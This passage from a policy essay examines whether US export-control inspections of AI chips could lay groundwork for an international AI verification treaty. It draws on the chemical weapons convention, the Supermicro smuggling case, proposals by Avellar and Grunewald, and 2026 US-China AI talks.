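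Those deadlines would work for counting chips, because an operator would find it hard to remove 1,250 servers while someone recorded vehicle traffic at the site, but they would work badly for checking what the chips had computed, because an operator can delete a model in minutes. To verify computation, an AI treaty would need sensors or protected logs in place before anyone became suspicious.

The rules on secrecy would also need to change. During a challenge inspection the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, which would hide what an AI inspector would want to see. The convention's limits on sample analysis would adapt better. The host can restrict the analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, and a secure computer could similarly test an AI model and release only a pass or a fail, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Harack (2026) likewise argues in *AI Verification*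 that new tools could let countries and companies prove compliance without exposing their secrets.

The convention's record is mixed. No member appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because each fears a visit in return. American law also lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, despite the treaty. Penalties are weak too. After the organization found that Syria had used chemical weapons while a member, the other members suspended its voting rights in 2021. BIS can impose a heavier penalty on a data center by refusing to license its next order of chips.

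### The checks as a foundation

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that export controls offer a chance to test methods that future AI agreements could use. Inspectors would learn from real attempts to deceive them, which a laboratory exercise can't fully reproduce.

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants had already sent servers to China and set up non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to see. One defendant allegedly pretended to work for the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should check the identities of company representatives, look for altered labels and test whether the equipment runs. International inspectors would need to make the same checks.

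They also want BIS to accredit private auditors, who could conduct many more inspections than BIS's own staff. For example, they propose asking owners at short notice to return particular chips, which would be hard for an owner who had sold them to a smuggler. Auditors trained on such checks could later work for an international body, and chip registries built for export enforcement could supply part of its inventory.

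This argument is convincing for the location of chips but much weaker for their use. Six of the ten methods that Avellar and Grunewald assess concern location. Only two concern use, and they rate one low in effectiveness and the other medium. The first compares a customer's stated purpose with its line of business, and the second audits how much capacity a cloud provider supplies to each customer, so neither examines the computation directly.

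Records may not be easy to share either. Most license information is confidential, and BIS has no export records for chips that China makes for its own use. BIS's filings show how many chips companies have shipped, but not how many are at a site now. Avellar and Grunewald cite the inventory reports required by Data Center VEU as a model, but BIS abolished the program within months of their paper. An inspection body would need record-keeping that continues even after a new administration changes US trade policy.

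### The checks as an obstacle

The Chinese government objects to the controls themselves and does not appear to have linked them directly to future AI inspections. But its objections suggest a serious argument against treating the checks as preparation for a treaty. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times reports in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

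Beijing sees American checks as a way to find out whether Chinese companies have obtained chips and then to stop them. After watching BIS use inspections this way for years, Chinese officials may suspect the same purpose when an international inspector asks for a customer list. China has already accused Nvidia of building possible back doors into its chips, and would probably suspect American-designed monitoring hardware too.

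The controls also give China more reason to replace American chips, because Chinese developers who lose access to rented chips abroad will want more domestic ones. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China got about a fifth of its AI computing power from rented chips abroad in November 2026. Among the clusters best suited to training advanced models, the share was about a third, equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. Tracking chips is currently practical because few companies can make them. If China makes more of its own chips, a treaty would depend more on access to Chinese factories.

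However, China was building its own chip industry long before the November rule and would probably continue without it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s even though the United States allowed them to buy some under license, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He took this as a sign that China was trying to develop its own chips, but thought it was probably many years behind.

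The rule also did not end talks about AI. Three days after BIS released it, China pledged more cooperation on AI at a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. This is weak evidence about whether China would accept inspection, since a general pledge commits it to much less than opening a data center would.

Inspection could also become more attractive to China if it led to more access. Baker and colleagues point out that reliable evidence about how customers use exported chips might allow Washington to replace some country-wide bans. The conditions on H200 sales are a small step in that direction, but the November rule makes access harder, and BIS has not offered to relax it for Chinese companies that accept closer monitoring.

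### The checks as an answer to a different question

The frameworks of Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues, though not mainly about BIS, suggest that its checks and a treaty serve different purposes. BIS mostly wants to keep computing power away from certain companies, while a treaty might let every company have it but limit what anyone, including an American company, did with it. Baker and colleagues note that finding a data center is much easier than working out what its chips are doing.

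Harack and colleagues separate agreements to share AI chips from agreements to regulate AI. They think countries can already verify a chip-sharing agreement if the supplier can tolerate the remaining risk of misuse. The arrangements with G42 belong in the chip-sharing group, because the United States sends chips and receives assurances, but neither side accepts a common limit on its own AI development.

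The best reply is that inspectors can't monitor chips they haven't found. Diversion directly threatens any agreement because smuggled chips could end up in undeclared clusters, so better export checks would help with Baker and colleagues' fourth claim. But they would help only where chips cross borders under American rules, and many of the largest clusters are in the United States.

The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Avellar and Grunewald focus on measures that BIS or companies could introduce in about a year. The computation checks a treaty needs may take five years. BIS can build useful inventories during that time, but it will not produce the missing methods unless it also pays for research on them or requires companies to try them.

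### What governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and the two governments opened a new dialogue in September 2026, but they have not agreed to inspect computing power. In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries set up a system to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

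During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China expected the next round in November. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said the dialogue rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity and that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI.

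The channel may require governments to collect information that would be useful for a treaty. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which incidents to report to each other. Such reports are a form of declaration, but neither government could check whether the other had left anything out. Chris McGuire, a critic of the UAE rule, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allowed.

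In November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Shared tests could help countries agree on which models are dangerous, but they could not prove that a company had tested the model it actually used.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Neither government appears to have announced a separate November round of the dialogue.

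Bessent leads the American side of the talks, and his department also helped write the November remote-access rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He could in principle offer chips in return for inspection, but so far he has said that the chip restrictions will remain in place.

Official discussion of verification has gone furthest at the United Nations. Its Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief on how outsiders could confirm how a developer trained an advanced model, what the model can do and whether the developer tested it properly, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. The board gives advice and cannot send inspectors. Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to work together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, examines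 what the two countries could verify and the limits on doing so.

The United States does not appear to have offered any of its own data centers for international inspection. It opened four of its reactors to IAEA inspection in the 1960s, but a similar offer is unlikely for now because Trump has declared that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and neither government has publicly proposed discussing data center inspections there.
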